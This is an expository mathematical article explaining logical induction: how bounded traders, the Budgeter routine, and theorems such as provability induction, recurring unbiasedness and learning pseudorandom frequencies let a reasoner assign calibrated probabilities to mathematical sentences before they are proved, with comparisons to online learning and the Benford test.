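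Garrabrant and colleagues enforce such a limit in their logical inductor with a routine called Budgeter. For each plausible world, it compares the trader's possible loss from the day's trade with the money the trader has in that world, then scales the trade down to fit the worst case. Suppose a trader with a budget of 10 dollars orders 100 shares at 50 cents each. It could lose 50 dollars, so Budgeter multiplies the order by 10/50, reducing it to 20 shares. Budgeter then cancels all of this trader's later trades, because the original order exceeded the budget. It doesn't change the trades of traders that stay within their budgets. Any trader that exploits a market risks no more than some whole number of dollars, so with a large enough budget it keeps all its profits.

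The limit makes the gamblers harmless in the repeated-coin environment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a mathematical version, in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain very distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. Suppose a trader buys one share of every sentence at 50 cents each, and the answer for each cluster arrives after the cluster ends. If the first four answers are true, false, false and true, the trader's results, in dollars, are as follows.

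| Cluster | Shares bought | Lowest value just before the answer | Value after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | −4.50 | −4.50 |
| 3 | 100 | −54.50 | −54.50 |
| 4 | 1,000 | −554.50 | +445.50 |

After the fourth answer the trader is well ahead, as "always heads" was. But just before that answer it could have been down $554.50, and in the next cluster its lowest plausible value reaches −$4,554.50. Even if it has been right about every cluster so far, its winnings are only about a ninth of what it stakes on the next one. Its lowest plausible value therefore falls without limit whatever the answers are, so it never exploits the market.

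With a fixed capital of 10 dollars, the trader can hold at most 20 shares at 50 cents until it learns the answer. It can buy one share of each of the first 20 sentences in the fourth cluster, or a fiftieth of a share of each of the cluster's 1,000 sentences. Either way it wins or loses 10 dollars, however long the cluster is. The same capital is enough to exploit a price that is wrong. If fair coins decided the clusters and the sentences cost 40 cents, a trader could buy one share per cluster and gain an average of 10 cents on each. With probability 1, its losses would stay bounded while its gains grew without limit.

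Betting once per cluster has the same effect as EvOp's rule of testing two experts again only after the last answer is in. Neither method requires knowing which questions share an answer, because EvOp always waits and the lower bound allows for all unsettled bets failing together unless the proofs rule that out. Both are therefore cautious even when the questions are unrelated. For example, twenty shares in twenty independent digits of pi tie up as much money as twenty shares that depend on the same digit.

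Traders are less constrained than EvOp by unresolved bets, though. A trader who bets on a program that runs forever ties up only the money it staked and can invest the rest, whereas EvOp would never finish comparing the two experts it was testing. A trader can also free money without an answer to the original question. The portfolio of A and B ties up 5 dollars at first, but after "A or B" is proved, it adds at least 5 dollars to what the trader can safely risk, even though neither A nor B has been settled.

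### Counterparts in online learning

Most parts of the criterion correspond to something in the standard protocol.

| Online learning | Logical induction |
|---|---|
| An expert gives a probability for each question. | A trader specifies how many shares it will buy or sell at each price. |
| Once the outcome is known, each prediction has one loss. | Each plausible world gives the trader's whole portfolio one value. |
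| The learner has a regret budget, a limit on how far it may fall behind the best expert. | The trader has a limit on how much it may risk. |
| Each round has its own loss. | No counterpart. |
| The learner's regret is averaged over rounds. | No counterpart. |

An expert can become a trader by trading shares in proportion to its disagreement with the market. If the expert gives A a probability of 0.9 and the price is 30 cents, the trader buys 0.6 shares. If the price is 95 cents, it sells 0.05. A trader can also bet that two probabilities are inconsistent without having an opinion on either, as the buyer of A and B does.

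A regret budget limits how much the learner may lose to its rivals, which can make any number of predictions before an answer arrives. The logical induction criterion instead restricts the rivals, since a reasoner only has to avoid being exploited by those whose possible losses are bounded.

The reasoner doesn't receive a loss for each day because a trade has no single value when the trader makes it. The trade is worth exactly zero at that day's prices, since the trader pays what the shares cost. Its value differs between plausible worlds, and proofs may never narrow these values down to one. The reasoner's prices aren't scored individually either. Only the combined value of a trader's bets counts, so a bad price that no efficient trader can recognize doesn't count against the reasoner.

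The criterion also depends on a trader's total gain, not its average gain per day. Suppose the reasoner makes no mistakes except on days 1, 10, 100 and so on, when it prices some sentence and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader that buys both gains 20 cents on each of these days. After a million days it has made 1.40 dollars, and its average daily gain keeps shrinking towards zero. But its total gain grows without limit, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

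If the reasoner instead makes this mistake every day for the first million days and then stops for good, the trader collects 200,000 dollars in total. The criterion permits this because the gain is finite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, even if every price on day 23 becomes zero.

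## Can it be right about theorems long before they are proved?

The logical induction criterion allows bad prices on any finite number of days, so its consequences concern the long run. For example, it implies that a logical inductor eventually gives theorems a high probability well before the deductive process outputs them.

Getting theorems right eventually is easy. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0, searches through all proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof, so every theorem ends up at 1. But even after proving a thousand similar sentences, this reasoner gives the next one probability 0 until it finds a proof. A reasoner that learned from the earlier proofs would raise the next sentence's probability before finding its proof.

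### Provability induction

Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. A program can then write down the n-th sentence in time polynomial in n, although its proof may be far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of every logical inductor satisfy

$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

This result is called *provability induction*. For a sequence of sentences that the theory refutes, the price goes to 0 in the same way. The formula uses the price of the n-th sentence on day n and doesn't depend on when the sentence is proved.

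The main example is a slow program, prg, whose output is always 0, 1 or 2. A fast program can write the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for each n without running prg, and each of these sentences eventually gets a proof. By provability induction, the price on day n of the sentence for input n therefore goes to 1. If the proof for input n arrives on day $2^n$ and the inductor has learned the pattern by day 30, it is confident about prg(30) more than a billion days before the proof, and its lead roughly doubles with each further input. Provability induction doesn't apply to the claim about all inputs, because it has no proof.

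Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. In the analogy, Hardy begins to trust new formulas after enough successful checks, even when he is still far from being able to prove them.

### Buy, wait and collect

The argument supposes that the theorem is false. Then for some ε > 0, the price of $\phi_n$ on day n falls below 1 − ε on infinitely many days. A trader can profit from this by repeating three steps:

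1. Wait for a day n on which $\phi_n$ costs less than 1 − ε, and buy one share of it.
2. Buy nothing else until the proof of $\phi_n$ arrives.
3. Count the share as a dollar, since it now has that value in every plausible world, and return to step 1.

The trader gains more than ε in each cycle. Every wait is finite, and another low price always follows, so the gains have no upper limit. The trader never holds more than one unproved share, so its losses never exceed a dollar in any plausible world. It therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

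Suppose that, for every n, $\phi_n$ costs 90 cents on day n and its proof arrives on day $2^n$. Suppose also that the trader starts on day 4. The values below are in dollars.

| Day of purchase | Day of proof | Lowest value while waiting | Value after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| 16 | 65,536 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| 65,536 | $2^{65{,}536}$ | −0.70 | +0.30 |

The last date in the table has 19,729 digits.

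The trader passes up many profitable purchases while it waits. It could have bought $\phi_5$ on day 5 for the same 90 cents and eventually gained 10 cents. But a trader who bought one share every day from day 1 would have paid 900 dollars by day 1,000, when only nine of its sentences had proofs. In the worst plausible world, it would be down 891 dollars, and this loss would grow without limit as it kept buying. Such a trader doesn't exploit the market, even though every purchase is certain to make money. Buying a share of "1 + 1 = 2" every day did exploit the market, because a single proof settled all of those shares.

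### Making the trader continuous and fast

The three steps break two rules for traders. The trader switches abruptly from buying to not buying at a certain price, and the steps require it to detect a proof as soon as one arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues give a version that follows both rules.

With ε = 0.10, this trader reduces its order gradually from a full share at 90 cents to nothing at 95 cents. It multiplies each order by the fraction of one share that it doesn't have tied up. A trader with 0.4 shares awaiting proof can therefore buy up to 0.6 shares of other sentences.

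Checking whether $\phi_4$ is settled can take much longer than polynomial time, so on day n the trader runs each check for at most n steps and treats a sentence as open until a check succeeds. It may detect a proof long after the proof appeared, but it always does so eventually.

Let s be the total number of shares that the trader has bought so far. It paid less than 1 − ε/2 for each, and at most one share in total is still open. In every plausible world, the value of its holdings is therefore at least

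$$(s - 1) - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)s = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,s - 1.$$

This is never below −1, and it grows without limit if s does. Suppose s had a limit. Then from some day on, the trader would buy less than half a share in total. Once it had noticed the proofs of everything it had bought earlier, it would have more than half a share of free capacity. It would use all of that capacity at the next price below 1 − ε, which contradicts the assumption.

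### The limit and the calendar

The argument holds however long a proof takes, as long as it arrives. The criterion doesn't discount late gains, so 10 cents on day 65,536 counts as much as 10 cents on day 5. But the length of the wait greatly changes when the trader is paid. The next table again assumes a price of 90 cents and a first purchase on day 4.

| Proof of sentence n arrives on | First payout | Second payout | Third payout | Tenth payout |
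|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day n + 1 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 14 |
| Day 2n | Day 8 | Day 16 | Day 32 | Day 4,096 |
| Day $2^n$ | Day 16 | Day 65,536 | Day $2^{65{,}536}$ | A tower of twelve 2s |

In the last entry, each 2 is the exponent of the one before it. In all three rows, the trader needs ten payouts to make its first dollar. If the price stayed at 90 cents forever, the trader's total gain would be infinite in each row, so the price has to go to 1 in all three.

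But at a price of 90 cents on each of the first 65,536 days, this trader would earn only 20 cents if the proofs arrived on day $2^n$, and more than 6,500 dollars if each proof arrived the next day. Provability induction permits either, since it gives no date by which the price must be close to 1. That date would depend on how many of these cycles a particular inductor allows. When probabilities approach the right values along the sequence in this way, Garrabrant and colleagues say they are assigned "in a timely manner", but warn that convergence may take a very long time. They also note that they chose their traders to keep their proofs simple and that a cleverer trader could profit faster.

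### Feedback that always gives the same answer

The trader relies on every sentence in the sequence eventually being proved and none being false. If $\phi_{16}$ had no proof, the trader in the first table would hold its share forever and never begin a third cycle. If $\phi_{16}$ were false, the trader would lose 90 cents, as much as it gains from nine true sentences. If one sentence in every ten were false, 90 cents would be a fair price on average, and the trader would only break even.

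Long delays also do little to increase regret when all the answers are the same. The squared loss on the n-th sentence is $(1 - P_n(\phi_n))^2$, which goes to zero, so regret per round also goes to zero, even if the proof of $\phi_n$ arrives only on day $2^n$. The general bounds for delayed feedback give no guarantee with delays this long, because they must hold even when an adversary can vary the answers.

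An ordinary learner could do this too. Suppose it has two experts, "always true" and "always 0.5", and a fixed learning rate. It receives only 19 answers in the first million days, but they all favor the first expert, and the second expert's weight goes to zero as more arrive. But this learner must be told which sequence it is working on. The sentence "prg(7) is 0, 1 or 2" belongs to infinitely many sequences, only some of which consist entirely of theorems. A logical inductor assigns the sentence a single price each day, and provability induction holds for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems at once, although prices may take longer to converge on some sequences than on others.

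Answers can also vary from one sentence to the next if a fast program can work out which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues use sentences of the form "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", which are true when the number of ones, n, is even and false when n is odd. Replacing every odd-numbered sentence with "1 + 1 = 2" gives a sequence of theorems, so the prices of the true sentences go to 1. Similarly, replacing every even-numbered sentence with "1 + 1 = 3" gives a sequence of false sentences, so the prices of the original false sentences go to 0.

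If a fast program can generate a list of programs that all halt, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the n-th program halting also approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this alone is no achievement, because a reasoner that gave every sentence probability 1 would do the same. But that reasoner would fail on programs that provably run forever, where the probability of halting has to go to 0. If a list contains both kinds and no fast program can separate them, provability induction doesn't apply.

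The sentences "prg(n) is 0" can have mixed answers of this kind. A good price for them depends on how often they are true, and late answers make that frequency harder to learn. But exactly one of "prg(n) is 0", "prg(n) is 1" and "prg(n) is 2" is true for each n. If each costs 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for a total of 90 cents, wait for prg(n) to finish running, and collect a dollar whatever the output is. The same cycle forces the three prices to sum to $1 long before anyone knows which sentence is true.

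### Earlier and later days

The choice to check the n-th sentence on day n is arbitrary. If $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so is $\phi_1, \phi_4, \phi_9, \dots$, the sentences with square indices. Provability induction applies to this sequence too, so the price of $\phi_{n^2}$ on day n also goes to 1. If these prices are close to 1 by day 1,000, the inductor is confident about the millionth sentence on that day.

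A different worry is that the price could be high on day n and drop again while the proof is still missing. Provability induction rules out repeated drops on a schedule that a fast program can compute, such as the day after each sentence's turn. Drops on unpredictable days need a further theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *persistence of knowledge*. Write $P_\infty(\phi_n)$ for the value to which the price of $\phi_n$ converges over time, and let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities. If the difference between $P_\infty(\phi_n)$ and $p_n$ goes to zero as n grows, then

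$$\sup_{m \ge n}\, \bigl| P_m(\phi_n) - p_n \bigr| \to 0.$$

The expression on the left is the largest gap between the price of $\phi_n$ and $p_n$ on day n or any later day. For theorems, $P_\infty(\phi_n)$ and $p_n$ are both 1. For large n, the price of $\phi_n$ therefore stays close to 1 from day n on, and the proof hardly changes it when it comes. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues use traders that check the first k sentences on day k. The traders buy any that are priced too low and sell them after the prices recover.

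The probabilities $p_n$ don't have to be 0 or 1, but a fast program must be able to compute them. The theorem also covers cases where the program can compute only a lower or upper bound on $P_\infty(\phi_n)$. The price then stays within that bound from day n on, up to an error that goes to zero.

### When no fast program can compute the answers

For the sentences "the $10^n$-th digit of pi is a 7", every price eventually goes to 0 or 1, but no known fast program computes which. Lower and upper limits don't help, because the only ones that are sure to hold for every digit are 0 and 1 themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues, who use digits even further out, apply a third theorem here, *preemptive learning*. It compares the price on day n with the prices of the same sentence on later days:

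$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} P_n(\phi_n) = \liminf_{n \to \infty}\, \sup_{m \ge n} P_m(\phi_n).$$

The *limit inferior*, written lim inf, is the highest level that a sequence eventually stays above, apart from an arbitrarily small margin. The right side of the theorem's equation is the limit inferior of the highest price that each sentence reaches on day n or later. A matching equation relates the upper limit of the prices on day n to the lowest price that each sentence reaches from then on.

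Suppose that every digit sentence eventually costs at least 10 cents, but that for infinitely many n, the nth sentence costs only 5 cents on day n. A trader can buy each of these sentences at 5 cents and sell it when the price reaches 10, gaining 5 cents whatever the digit is. The trader gets its money back when the inductor's price rises, instead of waiting for a proof as in the earlier cycle. If prices are too high, a trader can profit by selling first and buying back later. So if every sentence costs 10 cents at some point before a proof settles it, the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows.

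These trades can also tie up too much money. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader that spends a dollar every day on shares it can later sell for 2 dollars, but shares bought on day n can't be sold until day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent 1,000 dollars and received 500 from the first 250 purchases, so it may be down 500 dollars, and this possible loss keeps growing. They solve this with a general lemma about combining many small traders, each sure to earn at least a fixed fraction of what it trades. The combined trader tracks which investments have already locked in a profit and scales down new ones so that the open ones never exceed a fixed total. It would exploit the market if the opportunities didn't shrink to nothing.

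Preemptive learning relates a price only to the inductor's own later prices, so it doesn't imply that 10 cents is the right price for a sentence saying that a particular digit is a 7. Suppose every such sentence stayed at 30 cents until it was proved or disproved, then jumped to a dollar or zero. The highest later price would be 30 cents for the false sentences and a dollar for the true ones, so the limit inferior would be 0.30 on both sides of the equation. The matching equation would also hold. No one could profit by buying early and selling before the proof, because the price wouldn't move. A trader could profit only by selling shares at 30 cents and waiting for the sentences to be settled, since about nine tenths of the digits are presumably not 7s.

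## When are a logical inductor's probabilities unbiased, if answers come in correlated batches?

A trader who sells digit sentences at 30 cents is counting on only about one in ten of them being true. This strategy works if the frequency of true sentences converges, but when many sentences share one answer, the frequency may never converge. One example is the sequence of clustered sentences that kept the gamblers from exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call this sequence *clusters* and use it to work out in what sense a logical inductor's probabilities match the facts.

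### A good forecast with a bad record

The sequence *clusters* has blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in block k are true if the Ack(k, k)-th digit of pi is even. Ack is the Ackermann function, which outgrows every tower of exponents of fixed height. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is 61, while Ack(4, 4) is a tower of seven 2s, minus 3. Every sentence is decidable, but from the fourth block on, the calculation is far too long for anyone to carry out.

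A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of about 50 percent. Suppose the first five answers are true, false, false, true and false. The last column shows how far the average probability lies above or below the share of true sentences.

| Day | Latest block | True sentences so far | Share true | 50 percent minus share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 1 | 100% | −0.50 |
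| 11 | False | 1 | 9.1% | +0.41 |
| 111 | False | 1 | 0.9% | +0.49 |
| 1,111 | True | 1,001 | 90.1% | −0.40 |
| 11,111 | False | 1,001 | 9.0% | +0.41 |

As in the repeated-coin environment, each block makes up slightly more than nine tenths of the sequence by its end. The share of true sentences is therefore above 90 percent after every true block and below 10 percent after every false one. The record looks better only briefly, while the share is near 50 percent. During the fifth block, the share is within ten points of 50 percent from day 1,669 to day 2,502, or 834 of the block's 10,000 days. When two blocks in a row have the same answer, the second has no such days.

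Garrabrant and colleagues reject one natural correction, which is to check conditional probabilities. Given that the first sentence of a block is true, a reasoner should be nearly certain of the second, so the second would no longer count as a separate surprise. They object that a reasoner usually needs the plain probability of a single sentence. To calculate this for the 31st sentence, the reasoner would have to average over about a billion combinations of earlier answers, and small errors in so many conditional probabilities could make the result useless.

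### Calibration and bias

A reasoner is *calibrated* if about 80 percent of the sentences it prices near 80 cents are true, and the same holds at every other price. To check a range of prices, Garrabrant and colleagues give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its price. For the range from 75 to 85 cents, a price of 80 cents might get weight 1, a price of 75.5 cents weight 0.5, and a price of 75 cents or less weight 0. The weights change gradually near the edges of the range so that traders can use them.

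The *recurring calibration* theorem applies to any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences whose prices fall in the range often enough that the weights sum to infinity. If the weighted share of true sentences converges, its limit is in the range. Otherwise, the share comes arbitrarily close to some number in the range on infinitely many days.

A reasoner can fake calibration by assigning the wrong probability to sentences it knows are true. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to 100 sentences, of which only 60 are true. If it also assigns 80% to another 100 sentences that it knows are true, then 160 of the 200 are true, which is exactly 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore want a reasoner to be *unbiased*, which means that no efficient method can pick out a set of its predictions that are too high or too low on average.

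To pick out predictions, they use a *weighting*, a sequence of numbers $w_1, w_2, \dots$ between 0 and 1 with an infinite sum. A fast program must be able to write down the formula for each weight, which may depend on the prices in the same continuous ways as a trader's orders. Let $t_i$ be 1 if sentence $\phi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false. The bias up to day n is

$$B_n = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i \bigl( P_i(\phi_i) - t_i \bigr)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}.$$

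By the theorem of *recurring unbiasedness*, zero is a limit point of $B_n$ for every such weighting and every efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences. Therefore, if $B_n$ converges, it converges to zero.

To see why, suppose $B_n$ stayed below −2ε from some day on. The selected sentences would be underpriced by more than 2ε on average. Starting on any later day k, a trader could buy a small amount of each, scaled by ε/(k + 1), until it held about one share in total. The days before k can account for at most ε of the average, so the trader eventually gains at least ε. There is such a trader for every later k, and the lemma about combining many small traders then gives a single trader that exploits the market. The bias therefore can't stay below zero by a fixed margin, and a similar argument with sales shows that it can't stay above zero by a fixed margin either. Since the total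 weight keeps growing, each new sentence moves the average less, so a bias that keeps crossing zero must come arbitrarily close to it.

### What a limit point allows

Zero is a limit point of the bias, which means that for any tolerance, the bias is within that tolerance of zero on infinitely many days. Those days may be rare, and the theorem doesn't limit the bias on the others. With equal weights on all of *clusters*, a constant price of 50 cents meets this condition, but so does a constant price of 20 cents, because the share of true sentences passes 20 percent whenever the answer switches. If each block were a million times as long as the one before, the bias would be near zero on fewer than one day in a million.

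Ruling out the price of 20 cents requires a different weighting, one that gives weight 1 to the first sentence of each block (days 1, 2, 12, 112 and so on) and weight 0 to the rest. If half of the digits are even, half of the selected sentences are true in the long run, so the bias converges to −0.30, which contradicts the theorem.

With equal weights, though, no reasoner can make the bias on *clusters* converge to zero unless it can predict the digits. A theorem that covers every sequence of decidable sentences can therefore only guarantee something weaker than convergence.

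The difficulty doesn't arise when each outcome is revealed before the next prediction. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies a predictor in this setting and proves a weighted form of calibration that holds on every sequence. The paper contrasts the limit point in recurring unbiasedness with the full convergence logical inductors achieve with feedback. It also traces the use of continuous tests to earlier work on calibration by Kakade and Foster and to *defensive forecasting*, which chooses forecasts so that continuous betting strategies can't accumulate unlimited capital.

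### Betting one answered question at a time

The theorem of *unbiasedness from feedback* applies to weightings that select sentences far enough apart that each answer becomes available before the next selected prediction.

A *deferral function* f makes this precise. It assigns each number n a later day f(n), and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so a fast program can recognize day f(n) when it arrives. For example, $f(n) = 2^n$ qualifies, and so do much faster-growing functions that meet this time bound.

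The theorem requires f to be strictly increasing and the weighting to be zero except on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. A program must also determine whether the sentence for day f(n) is true, taking a number of steps at most proportional to f(n + 1), the next day on the list. Under these conditions, $B_n$ converges to zero.

Suppose the selected sentences have answers in runs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, in the same pattern as *clusters*, but each answer is available before the next selected sentence comes up. If the price is always 50 cents, the bias swings as before. One trader could try to profit by buying one share of each selected sentence. Another could start with 1 dollar and buy a tenth of a share of each selected sentence for every dollar it has at the time. Its wealth grows by 5 percent after a true answer and shrinks by 5 percent after a false one.

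| Answers so far | Latest run | Total gain with one share each | Wealth when betting a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 true | +$0.50 | $1.05 |
| 11 | 10 false | −$4.50 | $0.63 |
| 111 | 100 false | −$54.50 | $0.004 |
| 1,111 | 1,000 true | +$445.50 | $5.8 × 10¹⁸ |

The trader with fixed orders doesn't exploit the market, because its losses grow without limit. The trader who bets a fraction of its wealth can lose almost everything in the next false run, but its net loss never exceeds its original dollar. If long true runs keep coming, its wealth has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

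This only works because the answers arrive one at a time. In *clusters* itself, the trader would have to buy all 1,000 shares of the fourth block before learning the digit. It couldn't reinvest its winnings from the first share in the second, so the whole block would amount to one bet.

The general proof uses the same kind of trader. At the j-th selected sentence, with price $p_j$, truth value $t_j$ and weight $w_j$, the trader buys $\varepsilon w_j$ shares for every dollar of its wealth. If it later sells at exactly the true value, its wealth is multiplied by $1 + \varepsilon w_j (t_j - p_j)$. Because $\ln(1 + x) \ge x - x^2$ when x lies between −1/2 and 1/2, multiplying these factors gives

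$$\ln(\text{wealth}) \ge \varepsilon\, S\,(-B - \varepsilon),$$

where S is the total weight so far and B is the bias. Whenever B falls below −3ε, the right-hand side is at least $2\varepsilon^2 S$. Since S grows without limit, a bias that falls this low infinitely often makes the trader arbitrarily rich. The proof of recurring unbiasedness, by contrast, needed the bias to stay low permanently.

The trader can sell before the deductive process outputs a proof. By the next selected day, a fast program can compute the answer to the previous question, so by an extension of provability induction, that sentence's price is already close to a dollar or zero. The trader sells at that price. The small difference from the true value replaces ε with 2ε in the bracket and subtracts a constant, but the conclusion is the same. For a positive bias, the trader sells first and buys back later.

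### One sentence per block

In *clusters*, the theorem can't use one sentence from every block. The fourth block starts on day 112, and its digit is at position Ack(4, 4). No known method finds the n-th digit of pi in many fewer than n steps, so after selecting a sentence from this block, the weighting can't select another until about day Ack(4, 4). It has to skip the enormous number of blocks in between, and the next gap is even longer. Along these widely spaced sentences, the average price approaches the share of even digits, which is presumably one half.

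Closer spacing wouldn't make the theorem more useful. Each block starts only about ten times as late as the one before. If a program could find a block's answer by the time the next block began, its running time would be at most proportional to the day on which the block itself began. A fast program could then compute the answer on that day, and the inductor would learn to give the correct answer right away. Unbiasedness from feedback is therefore useful only when the gaps between selected days grow faster than any polynomial.

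The average probability could be near 50 percent even if the inductor assigned 20 percent to sentences in some blocks and 80 percent to those in others. We can check for this with a weighting that selects only the widely spaced sentences with probabilities above 60 percent. If there are infinitely many, at least 60 percent of them have to be true in the long run. So either the inductor has found a way to pick out even digits, or it assigns more than 60 percent to only finitely many of the widely spaced sentences.

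Some biases are detectable without answers. If a reasoner gives "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" a probability of 40 percent each, its probabilities are too low by 10 points on average, whatever the digit is. But if it gives them 20 and 80 percent, nobody can find a fault without knowing some digits. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) concludes more generally that, without answers, one can sometimes show that a predictor is miscalibrated, but never that it is calibrated.

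### Sentences that look random

The theorems so far concern averages. To show that the price of each sentence approaches the right value, Garrabrant and colleagues have to assume that the answers have no pattern that would justify a different price. They call a sequence of decidable sentences *pseudorandom* with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences converges to p for every weighting that a fast program can build from the prices. So no efficient rule can find a group of sentences that are true more often than the rest, even if it uses the inductor's own prices.

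For such a sequence, the theorem of *learning pseudorandom frequencies* gives

$$P_n(\phi_n) \to p \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The proof uses the trader from provability induction, which never has more than one share awaiting an answer. Suppose the price falls below p − ε infinitely often. The trader buys when the price is low, pays at most p − ε/2 for each share, and ends up buying infinitely many. Its orders are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend continuously on the prices, so they form a weighting themselves. Because the sequence is pseudorandom, a share p of what the trader buys is true in the long run. Once it has bought enough, at least (p − ε/4)s of its s shares are true. Its holdings are then worth at least

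$$\left(p - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)s - 1 - \left(p - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)s = \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,s - 1$$

in every plausible world, where the 1 allows for the share that is still open. This grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, in which every sentence is true.

If the digits are pseudorandom in this sense, which is plausible but unproven, the price of the n-th digit sentence on day n must approach 10 cents, so it can't stay at 30 cents.

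### Limiting the weight on open questions

*Clusters* isn't pseudorandom by this definition, because with equal weights the share of true sentences never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore leave out weightings that put too much weight on questions before their answers arrive. For a deferral function f, a weighting is *f-patient* if there is a constant C such that, for every n,

$$\sum_{i=n}^{f(n)} w_i \le C.$$

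If f(n) is a day by which a program could have worked out the answer to sentence n, then the total weight from day n to day f(n) is at most C. A patient weighting can give weight 1 to a single sentence of the fourth block or weight 0.001 to each of its 1,000 sentences. Equal weights on all of *clusters* aren't patient. With a weight of 1 per sentence, for example, the eighth block alone would have a total weight of 10 million.

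No single digit can dominate the average under a patient weighting. If C is 1 and the total weight has reached 1,000, at least 1,000 digits have contributed. If the digits behave like fair coin tosses, the share of true sentences typically differs from one half by no more than about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference shrinks as the total weight grows.

The stronger theorem only requires the share of true sentences to converge to p under patient weightings, for some deferral function f. The conclusion is still that the price of every late sentence is close to p. The trader in the proof now treats a share bought on day i as open until it has found the answer and day f(i) has passed, which keeps its purchases patient.

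For *clusters*, the n-th sentence's price on day n therefore goes to 50 cents, provided that no patient weighting built from the prices can pick out blocks whose digits are even at a frequency other than one half. The theorem covers every sentence in every block, including the millions that a patient weighting would skip. But the equal-weights bias keeps swinging between about −0.4 and +0.4, as in the table for the constant 50 percent forecast, so a standard that required this bias to converge would exclude the right answer.

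Earlier attempts to repair regret by giving later rounds less weight failed because the learner had to know how fast the delays would grow. A logical inductor doesn't need to know f or which sentences belong to the same block. f only has to exist, so that some trader can use it. Unlike arbitrary claims that programs halt, any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences has a computable limit on the delay, because a program that searches for a proof or a refutation of each sentence always finishes.

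The theorem also allows the target probability to vary. If some blocks are about whether a digit is even and others are about whether it is a 7, the prices can approach 50 cents for the first kind and 10 cents for the second, as long as a fast program can distinguish the two kinds.

### The Benford test

The idea of treating a fixed mathematical sequence as if it were random came from earlier work by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016). In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, they considered a program that quickly gives each sentence one probability and never revises it. They studied how these probabilities behave along an infinite list of similar sentences.

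Their test uses Benford's law, under which the first digit in many collections of numbers is a 1 with frequency $\log_{10} 2$, or about 30.1 percent. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. Each test sentence has the form "The first digit of $3 \uparrow^n 3$ is a 1", where $n$ is the number of arrows. One arrow means exponentiation, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation. With one arrow the number is 27, and with two it is 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is a tower of that many 3s, whose first digit we will probably never know. A program passes the *Benford test* if its probabilities for these sentences converge to $\log_{10} 2$.

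A program could pass by having 30.1 percent written into it, so the *generalized Benford test* requires the same success on every *irreducible pattern*. This is a set of decidable sentences that a program can recognize quickly and whose answers look like tosses of a biased coin. Suppose a program W that is K(W) bits long selects sentences from the set, and let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that it selects. The pattern is irreducible with probability p if, for some constant c and all such programs W and all m from 3 on,

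$$|r - p| < c\,K(W)\,\frac{\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The last factor comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of random tosses strays from its expected value. The factor is about 0.015 for 10,000 sentences and about 0.0016 for a million. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, so some will hit on a coincidence.

The post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* reports that an earlier attempt to pass the ordinary test failed. That attempt used random programs in the style of Solomonoff induction, a theory that favors simple explanations of data. The algorithm that passes the generalized test searches for a suitable reference class. For each candidate probability, it checks every short program that could pick out a subset containing the given sentence. It gives priority to a candidate that matches the observed frequency in a simply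 described class and still fits the observed frequencies in these subsets.

The algorithm goes through each subset in order and stops counting at the first sentence whose answer it can't find in the time available. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sentences are true, evenly spread, and the algorithm finds every answer except the refutations of false sentences in the second half. If it counted every answer it found, it would get 300 true out of 650, or 46 percent. If it stops at the first missing answer, it counts about 500 sentences and gets the correct 30 percent.

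EvOp's independent subsequences, the widely spaced days in unbiasedness from feedback, and the weight limit in patient weightings all guard against missing or shared answers by letting predictions count only as fast as their answers become available.

*Clusters* as a whole isn't an irreducible pattern, because a program can select every sentence, and the share of true sentences in that selection never settles. The first sentences of the blocks might form an irreducible pattern, and so might the second sentences, but the Benford algorithm's guarantee covers each set separately, while the result for patient weightings covers the entire sequence. The Benford algorithm also isn't designed to obey the laws of probability, even in the limit, whereas a logical inductor's prices do obey them in the limit. However, Garrabrant and colleagues give an explicit bound on the Benford algorithm's running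 time, although it is far too large for practical use.

A single undecidable sentence can stop the algorithm's count permanently. *Benford Test with Gaps* proposes a version of the test in which each sentence appears to be true, false or undecidable at random, with fixed probabilities. Its author knew of no algorithm that passes this version, and proved that none can meet a similar but stronger requirement.

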